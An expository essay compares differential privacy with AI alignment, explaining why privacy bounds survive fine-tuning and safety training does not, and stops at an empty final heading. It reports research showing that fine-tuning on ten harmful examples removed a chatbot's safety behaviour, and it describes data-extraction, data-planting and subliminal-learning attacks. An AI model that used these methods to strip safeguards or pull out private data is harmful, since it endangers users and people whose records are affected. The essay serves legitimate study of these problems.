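# Why differential privacy survives fine-tuning and alignment does not: a bound on information versus a property of behaviour

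## What do differential privacy and alignment each say about a trained model?

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any single record in the underlying data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 for statistics drawn from confidential databases. The US Census Bureau and large technology companies have used it, and NIST, the US standards agency, regards it as relatively mature. Developers have also applied it to machine learning, where the published result is a trained model. Alignment is the aim of making an AI system act as people intend, which for a chatbot includes declining to help with serious harm.

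A differentially private model keeps its guarantee for the original training data even if a stranger later fine-tunes it on unrelated data. Alignment comes with no such assurance. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. One possible explanation is that privacy researchers found a better definition, and that alignment researchers could still find one as good. Testing that explanation requires identifying what each property describes.

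A language model is a mathematical function with very many adjustable constants, called weights, which determine what it outputs for each input. Training sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring the error, and moving every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, many thousands of times. Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on a new and much smaller dataset. Qi and colleagues write the original weights as θ and the new ones as θ + Δθ, where Δθ is the change that makes the responses in the new dataset as probable as possible. Their formula doesn't include a term for how the model previously answered any other prompt.

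### Differential privacy

Models sometimes reproduce their training data. *Differential Privacy* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2024) describes how Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, trained a chatbot on people's KakaoTalk messages. The company had tried to remove personal details, but the chatbot still repeated private conversations to its users.

The definition starts from a mechanism, meaning a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases something. Here the mechanism is a training procedure and it releases a model. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one record. A mechanism M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

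$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta .$$

The inequality applies to any outcome, such as training producing a model that completes a certain sentence with Alice's phone number. The probability of that outcome when Alice's record is in the data is at most e^ε times its probability when the record is absent, plus δ. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped, so the record cannot make an outcome much rarer either. The probabilities come only from random choices inside the procedure. The datasets are fixed, and the inequality must hold for every pair that differs in one record.

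Epsilon limits how far one record can shift the odds, to a factor of about 1.1 at ε = 0.1 and about 7.4 at ε = 2. Delta is an allowance for exceptions, and it must be very small. A procedure that publishes each record in full with probability δ satisfies the inequality with ε = 0, as an exercise in the lecture notes *Properties of DP* (2021) illustrates. With a million records and a δ of one in a thousand, it would expose about a thousand people. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues therefore want δ to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017), the journal version of the 2006 paper.

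A survey technique from 1965 illustrates the definition. Each respondent is asked about something embarrassing and secretly flips a coin. If it lands tails, they tell the truth. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone with the trait therefore answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone without it does so with probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so the procedure is differentially private with ε = ln 3, about 1.1, and δ = 0. Respondents can deny that a "yes" was truthful, but thousands of answers together still give a good estimate of how common the trait is.

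For neural networks the usual method is a noisy version of ordinary training. At each step the program calculates how each example in a batch would change the weights, scales down any change that exceeds a fixed maximum size, adds the changes together, and adds random noise to the sum. Because the maximum limits each example's effect, an engineer can calculate ε and δ for the whole run. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a Google language model with a billion weights this way on a dataset of 13 trillion tokens (word fragments), and released the weights publicly. Their guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, where a record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens. They also took about a million samples of the training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50. They detected no memorisation in this model, but found some in every Gemma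 model in their comparison that Google had trained without differential privacy. The private training made the model less useful, about level with non-private models from roughly five years earlier.

### A property of the training procedure

The inequality compares two probability distributions over models, not individual models. A developer who publishes weights publishes a single draw from one of those distributions. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) therefore treats differential privacy as a property of the mechanism that reads the data. Dwork and colleagues describe a given ε as defining "a set of acceptable algorithms or processes".

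The same weights can therefore come from a private procedure or a non-private one. For any weights w, a procedure that ignores its dataset and always outputs w is perfectly private, with ε and δ both 0. A second procedure outputs w if Alice's record is in the dataset and all zeros if it is missing. Anyone who knows that rule can tell from the output whether Alice's record was included, so the second procedure does not satisfy differential privacy for any finite ε unless δ is 1. Because both procedures can output w, someone who has only w cannot tell which one produced it.

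That example is artificial, but auditors with much more access face the same problem. In *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization*, Bell, Thudi and colleagues (2025) consider an auditor who can submit datasets to a training service and examine every model that comes back. Given a standard cryptographic assumption, they prove that for any private training algorithm there is a second algorithm that trains privately unless the dataset contains a valid digital signature, in which case it trains with no privacy at all. Nobody can forge the signature without a secret key, so the auditor cannot tell the two algorithms apart. Bell and colleagues conclude that verification has to check the training process itself, for example by confirming that the trainer capped each push and added the noise.

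There is some evidence, however, that weights can support a decent guess about whether a model was trained with differential privacy, at least when the developer ran one of the standard methods honestly. Jiménez López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2023), in *Can we infer the presence of Differential Privacy in Deep Learning*, trained 160,000 small image classifiers, half of them with differential privacy, and then trained other classifiers to tell the two groups apart from their weights. They report that private training leaves a recognisable statistical imprint, even across different datasets and network designs. Detecting this imprint falls well short of establishing the differential privacy guarantee, which covers the worst pair of neighbouring datasets. A developer could add too little noise for the advertised ε, or append one person's record to the finished weights, and the imprint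 might look much the same.

### Alignment as a set of acceptable models

Alignment has no agreed formal definition. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) gives one that allows an exact comparison with differential privacy. Under this definition, a model is aligned if it belongs to the set of functions with a desired behaviour. In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts how long cancer patients will survive should predict shorter survival for later stages of cancer. A given function either has this property or lacks it.

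The same idea extends to language models. Let A be the set of all weights for which the model's answers are acceptable. A model with weights θ is aligned when θ is in A. To make this measurable, fix a distribution Q of prompts and a judge that labels answers as harmful or harmless, and set

$$A = \{\theta : \Pr_{x \sim Q}[\text{the answer of model } \theta \text{ to } x \text{ is harmful}] < 0.01\}.$$

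The 1% threshold is arbitrary, but tools for testing it exist. Qi and colleagues collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 in each of 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies. They had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and defined the harmfulness rate as the share of answers that score 5. On their list, a model could give at most three such answers and stay under 1%. Passing such a test does not establish that a model is in A. If the 330 prompts were independent draws from Q, a model with a true rate of exactly 1% would pass more than half the time. The requirement also covers little of what good conduct involves, since a model that refuses every request meets it perfectly. Some writers also use "alignment" to mean the goals a model pursues, which its answers to a list of prompts may not reveal.

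The definition is still good enough to show that alignment, unlike differential privacy, can be judged without knowing how a model was trained. Suppose two laboratories use different training methods and end up with exactly the same weights. The two models give the same answers, so by this definition either both are aligned or neither is. Yet the first laboratory may have a valid privacy guarantee for its training data while the second has none.

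### The argument from privacy to alignment

With both definitions in place, the case for expecting more of alignment takes five steps.

1. Differential privacy is closed under post-processing. Any computation on a released output that does not consult the private data again leaves the guarantee as it was.
2. Fine-tuning a released model on independent data is a computation of this kind.
3. So the privacy guarantee survives fine-tuning.
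4. Alignment, like privacy, is a safety property of a released model.
5. So a good definition of alignment should survive fine-tuning too.

Step 1 is a theorem that Dwork and colleagues prove in a few lines. "Independent" in step 2 means that whoever chose the new data did not consult the private records, except through the released model. The new data may still resemble the old. If the private records are used again, the privacy loss has to be recalculated. Sinha and colleagues warn against training a model in the ordinary way and adding differential privacy only during fine-tuning, because the model may already have memorised personal details from its first dataset, and private fine-tuning does not erase them. The conclusion in step 3 therefore applies only to the data used in the private procedure.

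Step 5 is persuasive largely because of the word "good". Fioretto and colleagues list immunity to post-processing among four things that a sound definition of privacy should provide, as long as the original data stay inaccessible. They illustrate the need for it with a case from the 1990s, when a Massachusetts agency released the health records of state employees with the names and addresses removed. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, spent 20 dollars to match the records against a voter roll and identified those of the state's governor. The protection had seemed adequate only because nobody had yet done anything with the released records. *Properties of DP* opens with the general maxim that "Notions of security should not be too fragile." A reader who accepts the maxim for health records may reasonably ask why a chatbot's safety training, which ten examples can undo, should be held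 to a lower standard.

Two faults in the argument suggest themselves, and they lie in different places.

One explanation for why alignment does not survive fine-tuning is that fine-tuning adds new data. The released model did not contain the ten harmful examples, and it seems unfair to blame a definition of alignment for what an outsider adds later. Privacy also depends on what is added, since the theorem in step 1 applies only while the private records stay out of the later computation. Perhaps alignment merely lacks a matching condition. If so, the analogy is basically sound, and a model that someone alters without new data, or with data that really is harmless, should stay aligned. Qi and colleagues found that ordinary instruction datasets with no harmful purpose also weakened safety, though less than the harmful examples did. A defender of this explanation can answer that those datasets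 were new data too, and that nobody had shown them to be harmless in the relevant sense.

The other possible fault is in step 4, where "safety property of a released model" may refer to two different things. Differential privacy limits how much the outcome of a past training run could depend on one record. Alignment is a condition on how the current weights behave, and a change to the weights can move θ out of A whatever its source. If this is the fault, then an edit that uses no data, such as rounding the weights to fewer bits, could in principle also end alignment while leaving the privacy guarantee intact.

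Which explanation is correct affects how researchers should try to make alignment last. If alignment is lost because fine-tuning introduces new data, they should look for a condition on that data that preserves alignment, as independence preserves privacy. If privacy and alignment are different kinds of property, no condition on the data will be enough, and researchers would have to restrict how a model may change or require something other than membership in A.

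## What exactly is the secret that differential privacy protects?

Differential privacy limits how much including one record in a dataset can affect the trained model. This is often summarized as a limit on how much information the model can reveal about a fixed secret. "Fixed" is accurate because the dataset exists before training starts, but "secret" can mislead because most people would take it to mean a fact about a person, such as a diagnosis or a phone number. Differential privacy does not stop a reader from learning such a fact by other means.

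### The goal that proved impossible

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a more ambitious goal, that no one should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that no useful database can achieve this in general.

Their illustration assumes that a person's exact height is private, and that a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. Someone knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact reveals little about her height on its own, but anyone who also has the Lithuanian average can work out her exact height.

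The general proof does the same with any secret. Let the secret be a string of bits y, and let w be the answers that users can learn from the database. An imaginary informant knows both y and w, and uses w to compute a string r that is as long as y and looks random to anyone without w. The informant then announces y with its bits flipped wherever r has a 1. The announcement is useless to someone without access to the database, but a user who has learned w can recompute r, flip the same bits back, and read y. Adding noise to the answers does not prevent this, since Dwork and Naor give a second version of the proof in which the user learns only an approximation of w.

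They admit that the informant is "arguably contrived", but one such case is enough to disprove an unconditional guarantee. The proof also assumes very little about the database, mainly that users learn things from it that they could not have predicted. A database that releases pure noise would meet Dalenius's goal but be useless. Encryption avoids this problem because the intended reader has a key that the eavesdropper lacks. A public database has no key, and the user it should inform may also be the attacker.

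In the height example, Terry Gross's height would have been revealed even if she had refused to be in the database. This led Dwork and McSherry to replace the absolute promise with the comparison between data with and without a given person's record. Dwork and Naor describe an insurance company that consults a database before deciding whether to cover Terry Gross. What it learns may well count against her. Differential privacy assures her only that her own record hardly changed the chance of that, and that staying out or lying would not have helped her much.

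The secret is which of two neighbouring datasets the mechanism read. The guarantee does not cover information that would have come out whichever dataset it read, even if that information is embarrassing.

### The same promise in units of information

Cuff and Yu (2016), in *Differential Privacy as a Mutual Information Constraint*, restate the comparison as a limit on information. Call the records X₁ to Xₙ, call the output Y, and write X₋ᵢ for all the records except the i-th. Their requirement is

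$$\sup_{i,\,P_{X^n}} I(X_i ; Y \mid X_{-i}) \;\le\; \varepsilon \text{ nats}.$$

The quantity I is mutual information, the average amount by which seeing Y reduces someone's uncertainty about Xᵢ. The terms after the vertical bar are what that person already knows, here every record but one. A nat is a unit of information, and one bit is about 0.69 nats. "Sup" means the largest value over all records and all probability distributions P that could have produced the data. Mutual information is undefined without such a distribution, but differential privacy assumes none, so Cuff and Yu take the worst case. Ünsal and Önen (2022) point out in *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* that the formula resembles Claude Shannon's for the capacity of a noisy communication channel. One record corresponds to the message, and the released model to what is received.

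The information form lies between the two usual definitions in strength. Any mechanism that satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0 also satisfies the information form with the same ε. An information limit of ε implies differential privacy with an epsilon of zero and a δ of √(2ε). If the records or the outputs can take only finitely many values, as they can for a language model, the information form and the (ε, δ) form are equivalent, in the sense that making the parameters of either one small enough makes those of the other small. The conversion depends on how many values there are.

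The two epsilons are still not interchangeable. An information limit of 0.7 nats would allow a mechanism to publish a yes-or-no record unchanged, because such a record contains only one bit, or about 0.69 nats. Ordinary differential privacy with δ = 0 would forbid that at ε = 0.7 or any other finite ε.

The conditioning on all the other records is easy to overlook, but an example from Cuff and Yu shows how much it matters. A database has one yes-or-no entry for each of n people, and every entry is the same, perhaps because an infection either spread through a whole village or never arrived. The curator publishes the average with enough noise for differential privacy. For 1,000 people and ε = 0.1, the noise is typically around 0.01, and the true average is either 0 or 1, so anyone can work out all 1,000 entries. Yet the conditional information is exactly zero, because a person who knows 999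 of the entries already knows the last one.

Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala had already made the general point that when records are correlated, as they often are in social networks, an outsider who starts out knowing little can gain far more than someone who knows all the records but one. Cuff and Yu show that if the records are independent, the same limit also covers an outsider with no prior knowledge. Kifer and Machanavajjhala also considered a stricter rule, "free-lunch privacy", which makes every pair of databases hard to tell apart, even pairs that differ in every record. This would protect the villagers, but they rejected it because it would also limit what the output could convey about the entire database to ε nats. As with Dalenius's goal, blocking every inference would prevent anyone from learning anything from the database.

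### What VaultGemma's guarantee is worth

VaultGemma's ε of 2 lets one training sequence multiply the probability of any outcome by at most about 7.4, apart from the tiny δ. That may be harmless or serious, depending on how probable the outcome was to begin with. Che, Xu and Yuan (2026), in *Memorization Is Not Extraction*, prove that an attacker's chance of extracting a secret from a private model is at most

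$$\delta + e^{\varepsilon}\kappa ,$$

where κ is the chance of guessing the secret without that record's help. For a random ten-digit number κ is one in ten billion. If the number appeared in a single VaultGemma sequence, an attacker with one guess would have less than one chance in a billion of getting it from the model. An outcome that is already fairly likely gets much weaker protection. At ε = 2, something with a 12% chance when the sequence is absent could have an 88% chance when it is present.

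In the information form, with δ = 0 and ε = 2, Cuff and Yu's sharpest formula limits the leak about one record to about 1.5 nats, or 2.2 bits. By comparison, a sequence of 1,024 tokens from VaultGemma's vocabulary of 256,000 could in principle hold about 18,000 bits.

These figures are for text that occurs in one sequence, and text on the web repeats. According to the technical report *VaultGemma*, Google's sampling could put a single document into the training data up to seven times, although for most sources it was fewer than three. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. To find out what it implies for all the copies together, change the dataset one record at a time. Each change can multiply a probability by e^ε and add δ, and the later changes also multiply the δs that came before. For k records this gives

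$$\varepsilon_k = k\varepsilon, \qquad \delta_k = \frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta .$$

Researchers call this group privacy. With seven copies, ε becomes 14, the factor rises from 7.4 to about 1.2 million, and δ rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. The attacker's chance of extracting the ten-digit number could be as high as one in 7,000. For a four-digit PIN, the formula gives a value above 1, so the guarantee no longer offers any protection.

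Longer documents get weaker protection. A 5,000-token document fills about five sequences, so seven copies fill about 35. Epsilon is then 70 and δ exceeds 1, so the document as a whole has no guarantee. Separate web pages that quote the same passage also count as separate records, and the limit of seven copies does not apply to them.

The (ε, δ) form is better for questions about groups because the information form doesn't extend to them. Cuff and Yu describe a mechanism that reads two records. If the records match, it occasionally publishes their shared value. If they differ, it occasionally announces that they differ. Someone who already knows one record can learn at most one bit, which is whether the other record matches, but someone who knows neither may learn a value of any length.

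### What happens to repeated text

Group privacy gives an upper bound on leakage, and actual leakage can be far lower. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, planted email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning dataset, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. They fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters, then prompted each with the text before a planted item and checked whether it produced the item. After ordinary fine-tuning, Meta's Llama 3.2 1B produced 95% of the items that had appeared 20 times. After private fine-tuning with ε = 5, none of the four models produced any planted item in 9,600 attempts. Some of those items had appeared 50 times, for which group privacy gives an epsilon of 250, too large to give a meaningful guarantee. Noor and colleagues acknowledge that a more determined attacker might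 have extracted some.

Google's test found no memorisation in VaultGemma, but it drew its samples evenly from the different parts of the training data. Diwan, Wang and Alabi, in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, argue that most such samples probably occur only once, and that models rarely memorise those. They instead tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. Given the first 50 tokens of a passage, VaultGemma reproduced the next 50 exactly in 7.6% of cases. The rate was 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which Google trained on the same mixture of data without differential privacy. Some of that gap may be due to Gemma 2 2B's larger size.

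Diwan and colleagues could not confirm that the passages were in VaultGemma's training data, but one of the model's completions was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string that no model could plausibly guess. Their result is compatible with the guarantee, which is weak for a passage with five copies and useless for one with hundreds. The number of copies may also explain why Noor and colleagues found no leakage at a looser ε. A popular passage could easily occur more than 50 times in 13 trillion tokens.

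The protection that VaultGemma does provide lowers its accuracy. The technical report compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of about the same size, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | ARC-Easy (school science) | HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | TriviaQA (recalling facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
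| Gemma 3 1B | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

The loss in performance varies a great deal by task. On SIQA, a test of social common sense, VaultGemma scores 46.2 and Gemma 3 scores 49.3. The loss is largest on TriviaQA, as one would expect, since many trivia answers appear in only a few places and differential privacy weakens the influence of individual records.

### What the guarantee leaves out

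Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* explains that if a fact appears in only one training sequence, the model's answers will be statistically similar to those of a model that never trained on that sequence. If many sequences contain the fact, the model will generally be able to supply it. This is deliberate, because a language model that could learn nothing from repeated text would be useless. But differential privacy treats a rumour about a private citizen that 500 people have posted the same way as the capital of France.

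A different choice of record would help in some cases. Where the data clearly belong to particular users, the announcement recommends user-level privacy, which counts everything one person contributed as a single record. This would protect a user's address if she mentioned it in 40 messages, but not if 40 neighbours each mentioned it once.

The guarantee also doesn't cover records added after the private training. Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma, one of the four models they tested, without differential privacy, and it then produced 46% of the planted items that had appeared 50 times. Google's guarantee still held, because none of those items came from Google's training data.

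Differential privacy also doesn't make a model truthful. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had several models write encyclopedia articles and used another language model to check each claim against the real Wikipedia article. On science topics, the real article supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims and 50.3% of Gemma 2 2B's. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the Wikipedia articles were all written after its release and VaultGemma had probably trained on them. The checker was imperfect, but human raters also found more unsupported claims in the private model's articles in a separate comparison of models fine-tuned with and without differential privacy.

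Ramesh and colleagues found that when a private model has failed to learn a fact, it tends to state something false rather than leave the fact out. They suggest that the noise in private training spreads probability over more possible next words, some of them wrong. In another experiment, they trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes over the data. Without privacy, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none, including those that appeared 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all.

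A false answer about a person may harm them as much as a true one, but it breaches differential privacy only if their record made that answer noticeably more likely. The same applies to any other harmful behaviour. A training procedure that outputs the same weights whatever its data is perfectly private, even if the model will help anyone build a bomb.

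## Why does the privacy bound survive fine-tuning on independent data?

Anyone can download VaultGemma and fine-tune it on independent data, including text chosen to make it reveal as much as possible. Google's guarantee for the original training sequences still applies to the result because, in the proof, the new dataset, like a coin toss, doesn't depend on those sequences.

### The proof

Let M be a private training procedure, let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, and let f be a deterministic function that turns released weights into something else, such as new weights. Pick any set S of possible results. The preimage of S, written f⁻¹(S), is the set of all released weights that f turns into a member of S. The result lands in S exactly when the released weights land in f⁻¹(S), so

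$$\Pr[f(M(D)) \in S] = \Pr[M(D) \in f^{-1}(S)] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[M(D') \in f^{-1}(S)] + \delta = e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[f(M(D')) \in S] + \delta .$$

The middle step applies the definition of differential privacy to f⁻¹(S). The definition holds for every set of released models, so it holds for f⁻¹(S) whatever f is.

Suppose S contains the models that complete a certain sentence with Alice's phone number, and f is a fine-tuning run with a fixed dataset and random seed. Then f⁻¹(S) contains the models that would give her number after this run. Many of them might show no sign of it beforehand. VaultGemma's guarantee already ensures that Alice's sequence could raise the chance of releasing one of these models by at most a factor of 7.4, plus a tiny δ.

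Real fine-tuning makes random choices, such as the order of the examples. Call them R, so that the result is f(M(D), R). For any particular value r the function is deterministic, and the inequality above holds. R depends neither on the dataset nor on the random choices inside M, so averaging over r gives

$$\Pr[f(M(D),R) \in S] = \mathbb{E}_r \Pr[f(M(D),r) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}_r \Pr[f(M(D'),r) \in S] + \delta ,$$

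and the average on the right is the probability that f(M(D′), R) lands in S. *Properties of DP* reaches the same result for δ = 0 by attaching the coins to the released output. The pair (M(D), R) is exactly as private as M(D) alone, and f is a deterministic function of the pair.

Fine-tuning on a new dataset W produces the model f(M(D), W, R), where W plays the same role in the proof as R. If W is fixed, it is part of the definition of f, and if it is random, we average over it as well. The proof requires only that W has the same distribution whether the training procedure was run on D or D′, so the bound holds whatever W contains, even ten harmful examples.

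For example, someone who knows Alice's number from another source could put it into W a thousand times, and the fine-tuned model would then give it to anyone who asks. The probability that it does so is close to 1 whether or not Alice's record was in D, so the inequality holds easily. The new data harms Alice but does not break the guarantee, because the guarantee compares two runs that receive the same new data. A requirement that fewer than 1% of answers be harmful makes no such comparison.

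An attacker may still extract more after fine-tuning than before, because fine-tuning may bring out something that the original model contained but rarely produced. This is consistent with the theorem, because the bound covers every possible attack on the original weights, not just ordinary prompts, and that includes an attack that begins by fine-tuning them.

### The chain from the records to the fine-tuned model

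Write θ for the released model and θ′ for the fine-tuned one. The dependencies are

$$D \;\longrightarrow\; \theta \;\longrightarrow\; \theta' \;\longleftarrow\; W ,$$

where an arrow means that the thing at its start went into computing the thing at its end. The only route from D to θ′ runs through θ. A general result called the data processing inequality states that in such a chain, θ′ cannot carry more information about D than θ does.

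To see why, let X be one record, treat the other records and W as fixed, and calculate in two ways how much θ and θ′ together reveal about X:

$$I(X;\theta) + I(X;\theta' \mid \theta) \;=\; I(X;\theta') + I(X;\theta \mid \theta') .$$

Given θ, the fine-tuned model θ′ depends only on W and some coin tosses, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative. Therefore I(X; θ′) is at most I(X; θ), and Cuff and Yu's limit on what the released model reveals also applies to the fine-tuned one.

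Fine-tuning can also destroy information permanently, for example by overwriting what the model had memorised. An edit that anyone can undo, such as listing the weights in reverse order, does not destroy any information.

### What "independent" has to mean

The diagram has no arrow from θ to W, but the proof would still hold if it did. Suppose an attacker probes the released model for a month, finds prompts that seem to bring out personal details, and builds a dataset W to exploit them. W is then a function of θ, some random choices, and V, which is all the outside material the attacker has. Once V and the random choices are fixed, W is a deterministic function of θ, and the proof works as before. The proof would fail if an arrow ran from D to W without passing through θ.

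The fine-tuning data W may also come from the same population as the private training data D. Suppose a hospital trains a model privately on a random half of its patients, and a researcher fine-tunes it on the other half. Someone who doesn't know how common a disease is could learn about one half from the other. But replacing Alice's record in the first half would not change the second, so the privacy bound still holds.

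Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017) argue in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* that differential privacy limits the effect of changing a data point but does not limit statistical association. In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's genes affect both her answer and Byron's, so changing her genes could affect the survey's result by twice what ε allows for one data point. Changing only Ada's survey entry leaves Byron's unchanged, so the guarantee covers that change.

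Suppose Ada's record is in D and Byron's is in W. If the fine-tuning isn't private, the final model may repeat Byron's diagnosis and so reveal a good deal about his mother's, but the bound on Ada's data point still holds.

The information form needs an adjustment here, because mutual information does measure association. With Byron's record in W, the fine-tuned model can carry more information about Ada's record than the released model did. The fix is to count W among the things the observer already knows, as Cuff and Yu do with the other records in D:

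$$I(X_i;\theta' \mid X_{-i}, W) \;\le\; I(X_i;\theta \mid X_{-i}, W) \;\le\; \varepsilon .$$

The second inequality holds because the limit applies to every distribution of the records, including their distribution given W. If the fine-tuner chose W after studying the model, V replaces W in the formula.

### When the same person appears in both stages

Some people's records may be in both D and W. *Properties of DP* gives the example of two hospitals with overlapping patients, each of which publishes a private analysis. The calculation for such cases is called composition. Let the first stage A₁ have privacy parameter ε₁ and output a₁. Let the second stage A₂ read the records again, along with a₁, and have parameter ε₂ whatever a₁ was. For δ = 0 and any pair of outputs,

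$$\Pr[A_1(D)=a_1]\,\Pr[A_2(D,a_1)=a_2] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon_1}\Pr[A_1(D')=a_1]\; e^{\varepsilon_2}\Pr[A_2(D',a_1)=a_2] .$$

The epsilons add, and in the general case the deltas do too. If someone fine-tunes VaultGemma privately with ε = 5, the value Noor and colleagues used, and both stages use the same unit as a record, the total epsilon is VaultGemma's original epsilon plus 5.

| Where the record appears | ε after private fine-tuning | ε after ordinary fine-tuning |
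|---|---|---|
| Only in Google's data | 2 | 2 |
| Only in the new data | 5 | No bound |
| In both | 7 | No bound |

At ε = 7, a record can multiply the probability of an outcome by about 1,100. In the bottom-right entry, Google's copy of the record still has its own bound of 2, meaning that deleting that copy alone would change little. This does not protect the person concerned, whose details are also in the unprotected copy. This matters for web text because a fine-tuning dataset scraped from the internet may well contain pages that Google used.

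With many private stages, simple addition overstates the loss. The advanced composition theorem, as Annamalai (2024), in *It's Our Loss*, gives it, bounds the total for k stages by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}+1} ,$$

at the price of an extra allowance δ′. For 100 stages with ε = 0.1 and a δ′ of one in a million, this comes to about 5.8, where addition would give 10. Growth close to the square root of the number of stages is one reason why private training is feasible at all, since each of its many steps consults the data.

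### When the fine-tuner can consult the records

The post-processing theorem applies to outsiders, but the organisation that ran the private procedure usually still has the data and may use it again without regarding this as a new release. *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure* (Gong and Meng, 2020) examines a case from the US census. The Census Bureau must publish each state's exact population, but it adds noise to more detailed counts, such as those for counties. The noisy county counts do not normally add up to the true state total, so the Bureau adjusts them until they do.

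The adjustment looks like post-processing, and the state total is public anyway. But the adjustment rule depends on the confidential data through that total. Replace one resident of New Jersey with a Californian, and the Bureau would adjust New Jersey's counts to a different number. In the proof, f has become f_D, and the two sides of the inequality now involve different preimages:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in f_D^{-1}(S)] \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[M(D') \in f_{D'}^{-1}(S)] .$$

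Differential privacy compares the probabilities of the same set under D and D′, so it gives no bound when the two sets differ. In the extreme case, the rule forces every released number to equal its confidential value, which removes all the noise.

Privacy can still hold when the proof fails. Gong and Meng show that some adjustments of this kind are still private with the original ε, including one for a table of two counts with a fixed total. They also propose drawing the noise only from values that satisfy the constraint. This at most doubles ε, provided we compare only datasets that agree on the published facts. Each procedure that uses the data again needs its own proof.

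A model developer could make the same mistake by fine-tuning a private model several times and keeping the version that performs best on the private records. Using those records to choose the fine-tuning data would also violate the independence the bound requires. *Curation Leaks* (Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues, 2026) studies developers who avoid training on sensitive data and use it only to select suitable examples from a public pool. In one common method, the developer scores each public image by its similarity to the closest private image and trains on the highest-scoring ones.

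Wahdany and colleagues show that a model trained only on public data can still reveal whose private records guided the selection of that data. To attack the finished model, they first plant a few crafted images in the public pool. Whether the method selects each one depends heavily on whether a particular private image is present, and training on a selected image leaves a trace that the attacker can detect by querying the model. The attacker needs to know the selection method and the candidate private images, and to be able to plant data. Planting is realistic when the public pool is scraped from the web. Adding noise to the selection so that it satisfies differential privacy greatly reduced the leakage.

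### When another model wrote the new data

Developers now often fine-tune on text generated by a model, and the effect on the guarantee depends on how that model was trained. If the released private model generated the text, W is a function of θ and the theorem applies. If a second model was trained on the same records with its own privacy guarantee, the epsilons add. If it was trained on them without one, its output can carry information about them that never passed through θ, and no bound remains.

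*Students Parrot Their Teachers* (2023) finds that training a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers does not reliably protect the teacher's training data, though some developers have hoped it would. For some examples, an attacker with access to the student can work out whether the teacher trained on them, even though the student trained on different examples. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* (Behrens and Zdeborová, 2025) goes further by using random data, which has no pattern to learn, so a teacher can succeed only by memorising it. The students train on the teacher's "soft labels", which give its probability for every possible answer. They then do better than chance on memorised items they never saw, and in some settings they get all of them right. In those settings, the labels contain enough detail to reconstruct the teacher's behaviour on every input.

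Research on subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, suggests that even a careful reader of the new data could miss such a dependence. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes their best-known example. A teacher model instructed to prefer owls generates sequences of integers. The researchers remove the instruction and any recognisable cues, then fine-tune a student model on the numbers, and the student comes to prefer owls too.

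According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), later experiments found that traits still pass to the student when another model faithfully paraphrases the text, and even when the text contradicts the trait. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang and Anand (2026) generated artificial sequences that matched only how often the teacher used each number, with no connection between one number and the next. Training on these sequences still transferred much of the preference, though a person reading them one at a time would have no reason to suspect it.

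These experiments transfer a preference, so they do not measure how much private text, such as a medical record, could leak this way. The effect is also much weaker when the teacher and student are different models, although *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) finds that larger datasets can bring out traits that were hard to detect in smaller ones. Still, the experiments show that harmless-looking data can depend on something no reader would find in it, so determining whether W is independent of D requires knowing how W was produced.

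### When later training tightens the bound

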